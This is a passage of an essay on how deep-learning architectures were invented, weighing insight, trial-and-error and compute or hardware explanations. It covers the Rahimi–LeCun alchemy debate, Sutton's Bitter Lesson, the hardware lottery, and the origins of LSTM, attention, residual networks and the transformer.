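Arthur did not think that human inventors work like his program. He wrote that the jet engine did not arise from a long series of small changes to piston engines. Its inventors wanted aircraft to fly faster and higher than propellers allowed, so they looked for a different principle. The jet engine thus combined parts that already existed, such as compressors and turbines, but it also depended on its inventors identifying a specific problem.

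### The alchemy dispute

The argument between Rahimi and LeCun in December 2017 was also about practice and understanding. Rahimi made his comparison with alchemy at NIPS, the field's leading conference, where he and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award for an earlier paper. His criticism included architecture. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi thinks researchers lack rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another.

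Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that Rahimi credited alchemists with achievements such as metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, and compared them to programs that recognize speech and beat people at Go. But alchemists also believed they could turn ordinary metals into gold. Rahimi did not want the systems that govern healthcare and shape public debate to rest on knowledge like theirs.

LeCun answered the next day that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but so is inventing new methods and tricks, and theorists seldom take up a complex phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods with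 proofs, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist later agreed with him about practical goals, but added that people who want to understand the terrain can sensibly start where there is light and then put up more lamps.

Rahimi replied to LeCun's post that alchemical approaches are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. He suggested that LeCun had become so good at building deep networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else. He hoped simple experiments and theorems would help newcomers, who find the field mystifying, learn this skill. LeCun approved of teaching newcomers but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, just as physicists have no exact general solution for three bodies moving under gravity.

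Rahimi and LeCun both accepted that practice was ahead of theory. LeCun considered this normal in engineering, while Rahimi considered it a fault that researchers should work to correct. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) narrowed that difference. In it, Rahimi and Recht explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult and were asking for "more effort in justification, not less invention". The rigor they wanted was mainly controlled experiments and secondarily mathematics.

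Their addendum also describes how practitioners adjust a network until gradient descent, or one of its variants, can train it. The architectures that survive are therefore ones that suit the training procedure, and a faster procedure can do worse on new data. This selection is good evidence that advances come from combining parts and testing them, at least in the later stages of design. But one of the talk's puzzling failures had an ordinary cause. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, stopped working after a change in how a program rounded numbers. A colleague found that the program was rounding one of Adam's settings from 0.999 up to 1. Adam divides by one minus a power of that setting, so it was dividing by zero.

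Huszár took a position between the two. He accepts methods that lack a theory but objects to weak tests of them. When he criticized scheduled sampling, a technique that trains a network partly on its own earlier predictions, some people replied that it must be correct because it had won a competition. He considers such a result weak evidence when it is the best of many runs. The argument was still going on seven years later, when Kolter (2024), in *Is this really science?*, offered what he called a lukewarm defence of alchemy.

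### Telescopes and steam engines

LeCun's historical examples hold only if one specifies which theory came later. Dutch spectacle-makers produced the telescope around 1608 by lining up two kinds of lens that they already sold, without a theory of why it magnified. This makes the telescope one of the closest famous examples of invention by trial combination. But optics was already an ancient subject, and Johannes Kepler had explained in 1604 how the eye forms an image. The theory of the telescope itself came after the first telescope, in 1611, when Kepler worked out how the instrument functions and proposed a different design with two convex lenses, which astronomers later adopted for its wider view.

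The steam engine did precede thermodynamics, which began with Sadi Carnot's book of 1824, but Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 depended on older science. It condensed steam under a piston so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated that pressure in the 1640s, and in 1690 Denis Papin had described a small cylinder that worked on the same principle. It is uncertain how much of this Newcomen knew, and by one early account he learned the best way to condense the steam when a leak let cold water into the cylinder. Watt's separate condenser, half a century later, is a much clearer case of diagnosis.

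Radio fits LeCun's pattern worst. It came before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied the existence of radio waves in the 1860s, about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory. Inventors can know something specific about why a device should work without having a complete theory of it, and the insight claim requires only that specific knowledge.

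LeCun's most relevant example comes from his own field, where he says most researchers ignored neural networks for years because the networks lacked guarantees. But rival methods often did about as well on the small datasets and slow computers of that time, so many researchers may have dropped neural networks simply because the networks did not yet perform better.

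## The view that computing power, hardware and data decide which ideas succeed

If researchers dropped neural networks in the 1990s because the networks did no better than other methods on the computers of the time, faster computers could bring them back into use without any new idea. The third camp explains most advances this way. Its members think many designs would work at any given time, and outside conditions determine which one succeeds. Their claim does not depend on how anyone came up with the design. It is false if rival designs perform much worse than the successful one even with the same computation, data and tuning.

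### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument for this view is Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training systems through trial and reward), concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The main reason, he argued, is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers, however, work as though they will always have the same amount, in which case building in human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to do better.

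Sutton describes a recurring sequence that begins when researchers build their own knowledge into a system. This helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers, but later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

Some invented figures for the word predictor show how this could happen. Let C be the amount of computation, with C = 1 today, and compare a version that contains hand-written rules of grammar with a general one:

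- with grammar rules: loss = 2.6 + 0.7 × C^(−0.1)
- general: loss = 2.0 + 1.5 × C^(−0.1)

Today the rules are ahead, by 3.3 to 3.5. The general version catches up with about 18 times as much computation, and with a thousand times as much it leads by 2.75 to 2.95. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget will buy 18 times as much in a little over eight years.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

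These are important cases, but Sutton chose them, and a fair count would include general methods that failed, such as the General Problem Solver. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialized and general models, notes that Sutton's argument is historical and that most of this debate rests on assertion and isolated demonstrations. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that might not hold for the next 70 years. He was also unsure whether language models are an example, since they use massive computation but absorb a lot of human knowledge.

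### Knowing the subject and knowing why learning fails

Sutton argues only against relying on knowledge about a particular domain, such as the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject. Most of the diagnoses in the insight claim are knowledge about training, such as the fact that a recurrent network's error signal can halve with every step back through a sequence. This holds equally for sequences of words, musical notes or share prices.

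His own wording allows for them. He says modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but somebody had to choose those notions. Convolution even includes a little knowledge about pictures, namely that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. He also says that massive computation succeeded in speech recognition once "a means was found to put it to good use". The insight and combination claims differ on how people find such means.

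Other researchers read him the same way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but argues that the system still benefits from specializing in proteins. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* quotes a study of reinforcement learning in which general methods for stabilizing gradient-based learning clearly beat improvements designed for reinforcement learning alone. The study presents this as a case of the bitter lesson, but those general methods address a known failure of training, so a believer in insight would also expect this result.

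According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), many people reduced Sutton's argument to the claim that scale is all you need. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), which draws largely on practical experience, explains why making a network bigger usually fails. The training objective must have no shortcuts, the data must be complex but learnable, the architecture must keep its signals stable, and the training procedure and machinery must both cope with the size. One common bug leaks a trace of the next word into the input. Only a large network can learn to exploit the leak, and its training then collapses. The post therefore revises the bitter lesson to say that, as computation gets cheaper, the most important methods are those that remove obstacles to using it.

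In that version, cheap computation makes a good diagnosis more valuable. It could also make trial and error more valuable, because a lab with more computers can run more trials. Sutton leans towards the trial-and-error explanation. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalize well to new situations, and that people "fiddle with it" until they find a version that does.

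### Hooker's hardware lottery

Every chip does some calculations much more efficiently than others, a difference Sutton leaves out by treating computation as one quantity. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because they consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors do slowly and graphics processors do fast. Hooker cites a network that took 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train in 2012. A year later, another group managed the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

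Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017, are an example of an idea that lost the hardware lottery. A capsule is a group of neurons whose combined output describes one part of an object, including its position and tilt. The capsules for a nose and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and the network recognizes a face if the predictions agree. A convolutional capsule layer multiplies small matrices at every position, whereas an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers.

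Graphics processors and similar chips are so hard to program that engineers hand-tune only a small set of common operations. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argue that this makes new research ideas harder to explore. Capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but they matched none of the tuned operations. The best solution Barham and Isard found was to build the calculation from operations the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

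Suppose a capsule network learns as much from one image as an ordinary network does from two, but takes ten times as long to process each image. In the time the ordinary network processes a million images, the capsule network processes 100,000 and learns only what the ordinary one would from 200,000. A good idea could therefore fail because it is slow, though capsules may have had other weaknesses. Hooker admits that it is hard to model what would have happened with different hardware.

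Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind warn on the blog Computer Architecture Today of a feedback loop in which chips favour certain methods, those methods come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialized chips for them. They also present the opposing case that neural networks won fairly, by producing results on large machines.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) goes further and denies that the successful ideas are arbitrary. Its author, who admits to overstating the point for effect, thinks brains and neural networks apply the same general principles to different hardware. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and reuses its neurons over time, while a graphics processor can work on a whole stretch of text at once.

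If hardware helps decide which ideas succeed, fitting a design to the hardware can itself be an insight. A recurrent network has to finish each word before it starts the next, so reading 1,000 words takes 1,000 consecutive steps and leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Attention makes up to a million comparisons between the same words, but they can all run at the same time. A researcher who removes the recurrence because they realize that waiting slows the network more than arithmetic does has made a correct and specific diagnosis. This is compatible with the remark by Dzmitry Bahdanau, one of attention's inventors, that the idea was waiting for faster hardware. Researchers can even plan ahead by designing methods for chips that are not yet on sale, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends.

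The reply doesn't work for convolution. Fukushima's convolutional network dates from around 1980, more than two decades before graphics processors became practical for general computation. He could not have designed it for them, so its good fit with the chips of 2012 was luck.

### Morris on datasets, and whether the transformer was replaceable

Jack Morris, a language model researcher, credits data for recent progress in AI. In his 2025 Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI*, he reduces that progress to four breakthroughs and matches each with a source of data that researchers had not previously used at scale.

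| Breakthrough | Year | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures |
| Transformer language models | 2017–18 | Text from the web |
| Training on human preferences | 2022 | People's judgements of which text is good |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Calculators, compilers and other programs that can check answers |

Morris thinks the underlying methods were all available by the 1990s. The loss that language models minimize goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the relevant kind of reinforcement learning dates from 1992.

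The dates fit less well than the table suggests. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the winners of its first two annual competitions used hand-designed features and misclassified more than a quarter of the images. AlexNet cut that to about 15 per cent in 2012 with the same data. By 2007, ten years before the transformer, Google had used up to two trillion words of web text to train models that count word sequences. In both cases the data came first, and people could exploit it only once they had a suitable method and enough computing power. Morris partly concedes this when he writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet.

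He also suggests that without the transformer, researchers might have settled on LSTMs or state-space models, and that these might have learned much the same from the web. As evidence, he cites a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed as well as BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. His description closely matches *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022).

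A state-space model carries a state x along the text, as a recurrent network does. At position k, with input u and output y,

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that stay the same at every position. Because there is no curved function between the steps, substituting each state into the next gives

yₖ = D uₖ + CB uₖ + CAB uₖ₋₁ + CA²B uₖ₋₂ + …

A computer can work out the coefficients CB, CAB and so on beforehand, and then calculate every position at once. The model can therefore use information from much earlier in the text, as a recurrent network does, without processing the positions one after another. Wang and colleagues trained such models and transformers of similar size on the same text, about 29 billion words and word fragments, and averaged their scores on eight language tasks.

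| | Standard layout | Layout with extra gating |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| State-space model | 79.8 | 84.8 |

The tie at 84.8 is good evidence that the transformer was replaceable, at least for this kind of task and at this size, but not that almost any architecture would have worked. The state-space model fell five points short until the researchers added gating, and earlier models without attention had scored well below BERT. LSTMs are even weaker candidates, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that their disadvantage grows with computation. The successful replacement also arrived five years after the transformer, used a training recipe developed for BERT, and, like the transformer, avoided the bottleneck of reading one word at a time.

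Morris also makes a bolder claim based on the tie, that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. But two designs can reach the same score without either being near such a limit. These two also differed by task, with the state-space model better at judging whether sentences are grammatical and the transformer better at some tasks that compare two sentences.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* offers a more cautious version of the counterfactual. It suggests that the transformer was perhaps the first and one of the simplest of a class of designs that are flexible enough to model language and can process many positions in parallel. Any design in that class might have worked, but researchers still had to find one.

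### Evidence that would separate the three views

Independent discoveries would show how replaceable an idea's inventor is. If twenty groups are working on a problem and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 61 per cent. If each group's chance is only 1 per cent, those figures fall to 18 and 2 per cent. Frequent duplicates soon after a new chip or dataset appears would therefore suggest that no single inventor mattered much and that outside conditions set the timing. They would not show whether the groups had all made the same diagnosis or tried the same combination.

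The duplicates also have to be independent. Wang and colleagues mention several groups that were adapting state-space models to language at about the same time, and another that had already added gating. But these groups were building on the same earlier papers. Hooker's history of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates a network's gradients, is better evidence. Researchers invented it three times between the 1960s and the 1980s, so the idea was not especially scarce. It became important only later.

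A more direct test is to give an old design the same computation and data as its successor. If the old one catches up, the new idea was not responsible for the improvement. The retuned LSTM that beat newer word predictors is one example, and image recognition provides a much larger one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, found that the new design needed a quarter to half the computation of ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015, to perform equally well. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a convolutional design from 2021 and about four billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as Vision Transformers trained with comparable computation.

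Even this comparison depended on the chip. On one generation of Google's chips, the largest convolutional network took about 110,000 core hours to train, while a transformer of similar accuracy took an estimated 120,000. On the previous generation, the transformer took fewer core hours, 210,000 against roughly 250,000 for the convolutional network.

Such comparisons can still be unfair to the older design. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a fashionable model attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which improves its results. Smith and colleagues avoided some of this by using a strong convolutional network, but people had spent six years improving on the ResNet, so the result is weaker evidence that ideas are unimportant. They conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which a footnote defines as one that is expressive enough and has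 stable gradients. Researchers took decades to learn how to build deep networks with stable gradients.

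## What the inventors of four architectures knew beforehand

Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, gave a precise account of unstable gradients in his 1991 thesis, six years before he and his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM. The record is less clear for attention, residual networks and the transformer, where most of the evidence comes from the original papers and from interviews given years later.

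### LSTM and the vanishing error signal

Take a single neuron that feeds its output back into itself with weight w. At each step its output is f(w × previous output + new input). To correct a mistake, gradient descent has to work out how much every earlier step contributed to it. Each step back multiplies the error signal by w and by f′, the slope of f at that step. After q steps, the signal has changed by a factor of

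f′₁w × f′₂w × … × f′_q w

Networks at the time usually used the sigmoid for f. Its slope is f(1 − f), which is never more than 0.25. With w = 1, at most 0.25⁷, or 0.00006, of the signal remains after seven steps, and at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², after twenty. If the word predictor wrongly chooses "was" after "The letters that my aunt kept in the shoebox", the correction that reaches "letters" is at least 16,000 times weaker than the one that reaches "shoebox". Training therefore does almost nothing to make the network store the earlier word.

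*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained why the obvious fixes fail. A large weight pushes the neuron onto the flat part of the sigmoid. If the previous output was 0.5 and there is no other input, a weight of 4 multiplies the signal by 0.42 per step, but a weight of 8 multiplies it by only 0.14. Taking larger training steps strengthens the corrections for recent and distant words by the same factor, so the recent ones still dominate. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line removes the limit on the slope, but then the signal can explode. If it is multiplied by 1.5 per step, it grows more than 3,000-fold in twenty steps. Adding neurons doesn't help much either, since Hochreiter proved that the signal in a network of n sigmoid neurons decays exponentially if every weight is smaller than 4/n.

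The remedy follows from the same formula. For the signal to pass back unchanged, f′w must equal 1 at every step, so f must be a straight line. The simplest solution is f(x) = x with w = 1. A neuron like this also keeps its value indefinitely. The diagnosis was so specific that solving an equation gave the central part of the design.

On its own, however, such a neuron worked only on simple problems. The same incoming weight has to let "letters" in and keep "aunt" and "shoebox" out, so training pulls it in both directions. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, since it has to deliver the stored value when the verb is due and stop it from disturbing other predictions before then. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added a gate on each side:

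state(t) = state(t − 1) + input gate × new material

output(t) = output gate × h(state(t))

Here h just rescales the state. The resulting network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

Most of the LSTM's components had close precedents. Other researchers had already put multiplying units into recurrent networks, and in 1993 a group had built a unit that added each new input to its old value. That unit resembled the LSTM's memory cell without its gates, and new inputs kept disturbing what it had stored. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis of the vanishing error signal in 1994, but they responded by testing alternatives to gradient descent, such as simulated annealing, a partly random search. So knowing that the signal vanishes did not by itself lead researchers to the LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also asked what would keep the signal constant,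 and then why their first answer failed.

They also tried guessing all of a network's weights at random, over and over, and found that this solved many of the field's test problems faster than the algorithms other researchers had designed for them. They concluded that the problems were too easy, since guessing becomes hopeless once a network needs many weights or precise ones. This result also meant that a method's success on those problems had been poor evidence of its inventor's understanding.

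Their diagnosis was right but incomplete, because a memory that never fades fills up when the network reads a long stream of text with no clear breaks. Around 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a third gate that lets the cell forget, and most people now mean this version when they say LSTM. The forget gate multiplies the old state by a number below 1, so the design loses some of the constant flow that the original was meant to guarantee.

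### Attention and the single list of numbers

By 2014 recurrent networks could translate. An encoder network turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder network wrote the translation from that list. In the system built at Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, the encoder had 1,000 neurons to represent the sentence, whether it had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* that squeezing every sentence into a list of fixed length limited the method's performance.

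Their design keeps a separate list hⱼ for each source word. For each word i of the translation, the decoder receives its own weighted average of these lists:

cᵢ = aᵢ₁h₁ + aᵢ₂h₂ + … + aᵢₙhₙ

A small network scores how relevant each source word is to the decoder's current state, and the exponential formula for attention turns the scores into the weights a. A small change in a score changes the average only slightly, so gradient descent can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

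If the conjecture is right, translations should get worse as sentences get longer, and attention should prevent this. In the tests, the old system's quality dropped sharply with length, while the best attention model showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. The researchers measured quality by BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the old system scored 17.8 and the attention model 26.8. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5.

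Attention may not account for the whole gain, because Bahdanau and colleagues also changed the encoder. The new encoder read each sentence in both directions, with 1,000 neurons for each. Attention also helped with sentences of every length, so either the fixed list was already too small for short sentences, or the new design had some further advantage that the conjecture doesn't explain.

It is harder to establish that the diagnosis came first. The same group had measured the decline on long sentences, but it published that measurement in the same month as the attention paper. The best evidence is Bahdanau's account, given a decade later in an email to the researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, he was looking for a way around the bottleneck while an intern in the laboratory. Inspired by a model of Alex Graves's, he first thought of using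 two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, but this was too complicated to build before the internship ended.

He then made the cursors move together, so that each new word drew on the source word at the matching position. This worked, but he found it inelegant. It also handles changes in word order badly. "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, so cursors moving in step would pair "zone" with "European". Finally he remembered translation exercises from school, in which his eyes went back and forth between the two texts. This gave him the idea of letting the decoder learn where to put its cursor, which he recalled "worked great from the very first try".

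If his memory is accurate, this is what we would expect insight to look like. All three versions he tried gave the decoder access to individual source words. Bengio remembers the reasoning similarly. He compared the old method to reading a whole book in French and then writing the English translation from memory. Bengio also knew of earlier vision networks that focused on one part of an image at a time.

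In *Pandemonium* (2025), a history of the transformer, Bahdanau himself describes attention as "a nearly obvious idea" that needed faster graphics processors. He thinks someone would soon have found it even if he and Graves had been working on something else. The timing supports him, since Graves's group and another at Facebook published networks with similar mechanisms that same autumn. Bahdanau says his laboratory developed its version independently. Schmidhuber claims priority for work from the early 1990s, in which one network rapidly rewrites the weights of another. The calculation closely resembles a simplified form of attention, but it had little influence at the time.

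More hardware could also ease the bottleneck without any new idea. A Google team that included Ilya Sutskever used a very large LSTM without attention and came close to matching the best conventional translation system. Their model ran on eight graphics processors, while Bahdanau's used one. So the third camp has a good case that hardware determined the timing and that Bahdanau was replaceable. But he seems to have reached his design by working out what was wrong with the previous one.

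### Residual networks and layers that fail to copy

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, began with an odd fact about ordinary, or "plain", networks. Adding layers to one that was already fairly deep made it worse. Their percentages of misclassified images on ImageNet were:

| | Plain | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
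| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The deeper plain network made more errors than the shallower one even on its training images, so it was failing to learn those images rather than memorizing them. On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 56 layers also had a higher training error than one of 20.

Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that a 34-layer network shouldn't do worse in training than an 18-layer one if training works properly. If the trained 18-layer network is given 16 extra layers that only copy their input, the resulting 34-layer network gives exactly the same answers. Weights that do at least as well therefore exist, and gradient descent isn't finding them. The researchers inferred that gradient descent has difficulty making a stack of layers copy its input, and that the designer should make copying easy. With a residual connection, the output is x + F(x), where x is the input, so the layers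 copy perfectly if training shrinks the weights in F to zero.

The table has the same pattern as the invented losses for the word predictor. At 18 layers, the residual connections reduce the error by only 0.06 points. Extra depth alone raises it by 0.60, but both changes together lower it by 2.91. Someone who tested each change separately and looked only at the final error would probably have rejected both. Real networks therefore do have interactions that testing one change at a time would miss. A researcher could still have succeeded by luck, without a diagnosis, by keeping the connections because they made the 18-layer network train faster.

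Kaiming He and colleagues knew where training failed but not why. They thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause because their networks used normalization and they had checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. Training for three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the explanation to future research. Their diagnosis still meets the definition of insight because it identified a specific limitation and a change that should remove it, but it is shallower than that of Hochreiter, who could derive the failure from the equations.

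Kaiming He and colleagues tested one consequence of their reasoning. If the layers only need to make small corrections to a copy of their input, their outputs should be small. The outputs were generally smaller than in plain networks, and shrank further as the networks got deeper. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, and its error on the CIFAR-10 training images fell below 0.1 per cent. Its error on new images was 7.93 per cent, compared with 6.43 per cent for a network of 110 layers, a difference they attributed to memorization. This fits their view that the connections make deep networks easier to train, though more depth is not guaranteed to be useful.

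The solution was not entirely new. Seven months earlier, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had introduced a design for the same purpose and trained networks with hundreds of layers. Each layer has a gate T between 0 and 1:

output = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

When T is 0, the layer copies its input. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this design came from the LSTM. The path that carries x past the layer plays the same role as the memory cell's connection to its own past. The similarity is even clearer in a residual network, where each layer adds something to x, just as each time step in the original LSTM adds something to the state.

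Kaiming He and colleagues describe highway networks as concurrent work and cite the LSTM paper for the gates. Their own connections have no gates, so they are always open. They note that highway networks had not become more accurate at depths above 100 layers. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network they cite had an error of 7.54 per cent with 2.3 million weights, while their 110-layer network reached 6.43 per cent with 1.7 million. They also mention much older networks with a direct connection from input to output. All the components therefore already existed, and the main novelty was removing the gates.

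The limitation was already in print. Kaiming He and his co-author Jian Sun had reported in an earlier paper that extra layers can raise the training error, and so had Srivastava and colleagues. It is much less clear how many designs He's team tried. They published results for three kinds of connection, with errors of 25.03, 24.52 and 24.19 per cent. The version with no additional weights had the highest error, but all three did far better than the plain network. These are close variants of one idea, as we would expect if the insight claim were right, but the team does not mention in the paper any rival designs it may have abandoned.

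### The transformer's diagnosis

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. By 2017 several groups wanted to remove the recurrence, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave two reasons for doing so. One was the idle time that reading word by word forces on parallel chips. The other was that information has to pass through every intermediate step to get from one end of a sentence to the other. Their comparison, worked out here for a sentence of 50 words with 512 numbers per word and ignoring constant factors, comes to this:

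| Type of layer | Steps that must happen in order | Longest path between two words | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 50 | 50 | 13.1 million |
| Convolutional, 3 words wide | 1 | About 4, with several spaced-out layers | 39.3 million |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | 1.3 million |

For ordinary sentences attention is the cheapest of the three. The recurrent layer becomes cheaper only when the text has more than 512 words.

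Noam Shazeer described the hardware problem more precisely in a later interview, The Batch's *AI Transformed*. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. Suppose an LSTM multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of a million weights at every word. The chip has to fetch all million weights from memory and uses each only once. Shazeer estimated that fetching takes 99 per cent of the calculation's time. A network that processes 50 words together can use each weight 50 times per fetch. An LSTM could get the same benefit by processing many sentences at once, but the intermediate results then filled the memory, which limited the size of the model and the length of the text. These problems had frustrated Shazeer for some time when he overheard colleagues in a corridor talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and he joined them.

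This diagnosis was correct, but many others had made it. Vaswani and colleagues list three earlier convolutional designs that were meant to reduce step-by-step processing, and researchers outside their team had built two of them. Wanting to use parallel chips was therefore not a reason to choose attention over convolution. Path length was a stronger reason, and on that point they cite a 2001 paper by Hochreiter, Bengio, Schmidhuber and Paolo Frasconi on the vanishing error signal. Part of the case for abandoning the LSTM therefore came from the same analysis that had led to it.

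In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit and three colleagues had already built a model that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Pandemonium* reports that it achieved the best result on a standard test with almost ten times fewer weights than an LSTM-based rival. According to a note in the 2017 paper, Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to test the idea. In *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) illustrated the argument with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Attention can compare "bank" directly with "river" to tell which kind of bank this is.

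Later results suggest that Uszkoreit and his colleagues were right about the hardware problem with recurrent networks, but that attention was not the only way to fix it. The state-space model that tied with a transformer on eight language tasks also processes all positions at once, and it has no attention.

### The transformer's trials

The diagnosis led the team to a network built from attention but did not settle most of the details. The note in the paper credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants" and Llion Jones with experimenting on others. The team got some important components almost by accident when it adopted Tensor2Tensor, a software library that Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez had been developing. The library turned on new techniques by default, including a form of normalization and a gradual increase in the size of the training steps. Gomez later said it was funny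 how Kaiser's "random additions" had turned out to be crucial.

Ashish Vaswani recalls that the team started with a bare model, added convolutions and later removed them. For a while the design was so mixed that Shazeer suggested calling it CargoNet, for convolution, attention, recognition and Google. Jones said at a 2024 NVIDIA panel that the team had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that to their surprise it got better. The paper's title came from these experiments.

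Their surprise shows that the team did not know in advance that attention would be enough. They removed recurrence because of their diagnosis, but they needed an ablation to find out whether convolution would still be useful alongside attention. Jones has also said, in a talk quoted in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, that they designed the transformer to run as fast as possible on the hardware of the time. Both of his statements can be true, since the team could have a firm goal and still need experiments to find out which parts served it.

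The paper includes a table of variants, with scores for English-to-German translation. Some of the results were:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard model, with 6 layers and 8 heads | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| 8 layers | 25.5 |
| Inner layers twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Shorter lists for comparing words (16 numbers, not 64) | 25.1 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
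| Learned positions | 25.7 |

A head is one set of attention weights. With eight heads, each layer compares the words in eight different ways at once.

Nearly all of these variants change only the settings of a single design. None removes the residual connections or the normalization, and none includes the convolutions that Jones describes throwing away. *Pandemonium* adds that the published results covered only a fraction of the experiments. Someone who read only the paper would see a team adjusting a finished architecture, and would badly underestimate the trial and error that came before it. Vaswani and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary between identical training runs, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.3 may be due to chance.

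The paper gives reasons of varying quality for several smaller choices. The best one explains why the team divided every attention score by 8. To score two words, attention multiplies two lists of 64 numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. If the numbers are random with a typical size of 1, the total has a typical size of √64, or 8. Two scores that differ by 8 get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Changing a score slightly then has almost no effect, so the gradient nearly disappears. The team presented this explanation only as a suspicion, but it is specific and its numbers are easy to calculate. Other researchers had already found that unscaled scores of this kind do worse when the lists are long.

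Attention by itself ignores word order, so the team added a pattern of sine waves to mark each position. They hypothesized that this would make relative distances easier to learn, but letting the network learn its own position markers worked just as well. They kept the sine waves in case these helped with texts longer than any in training. The team also wrote that they "found it beneficial" to use multiple heads and explained that a single head averages too much together. They may have predicted this benefit or explained it only after seeing the results.

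Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones gave in Munich, reports that he considers the transformer an engineering feat rather than an architectural breakthrough. But in another talk, covered by VentureBeat, he recalled that researchers just before 2017 were endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains, and that the transformer made this work seem irrelevant. This is some evidence for insight, because many people were running trials, but trials that kept the recurrence could not lead them to a design without it.

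### Gwern's imaginary history

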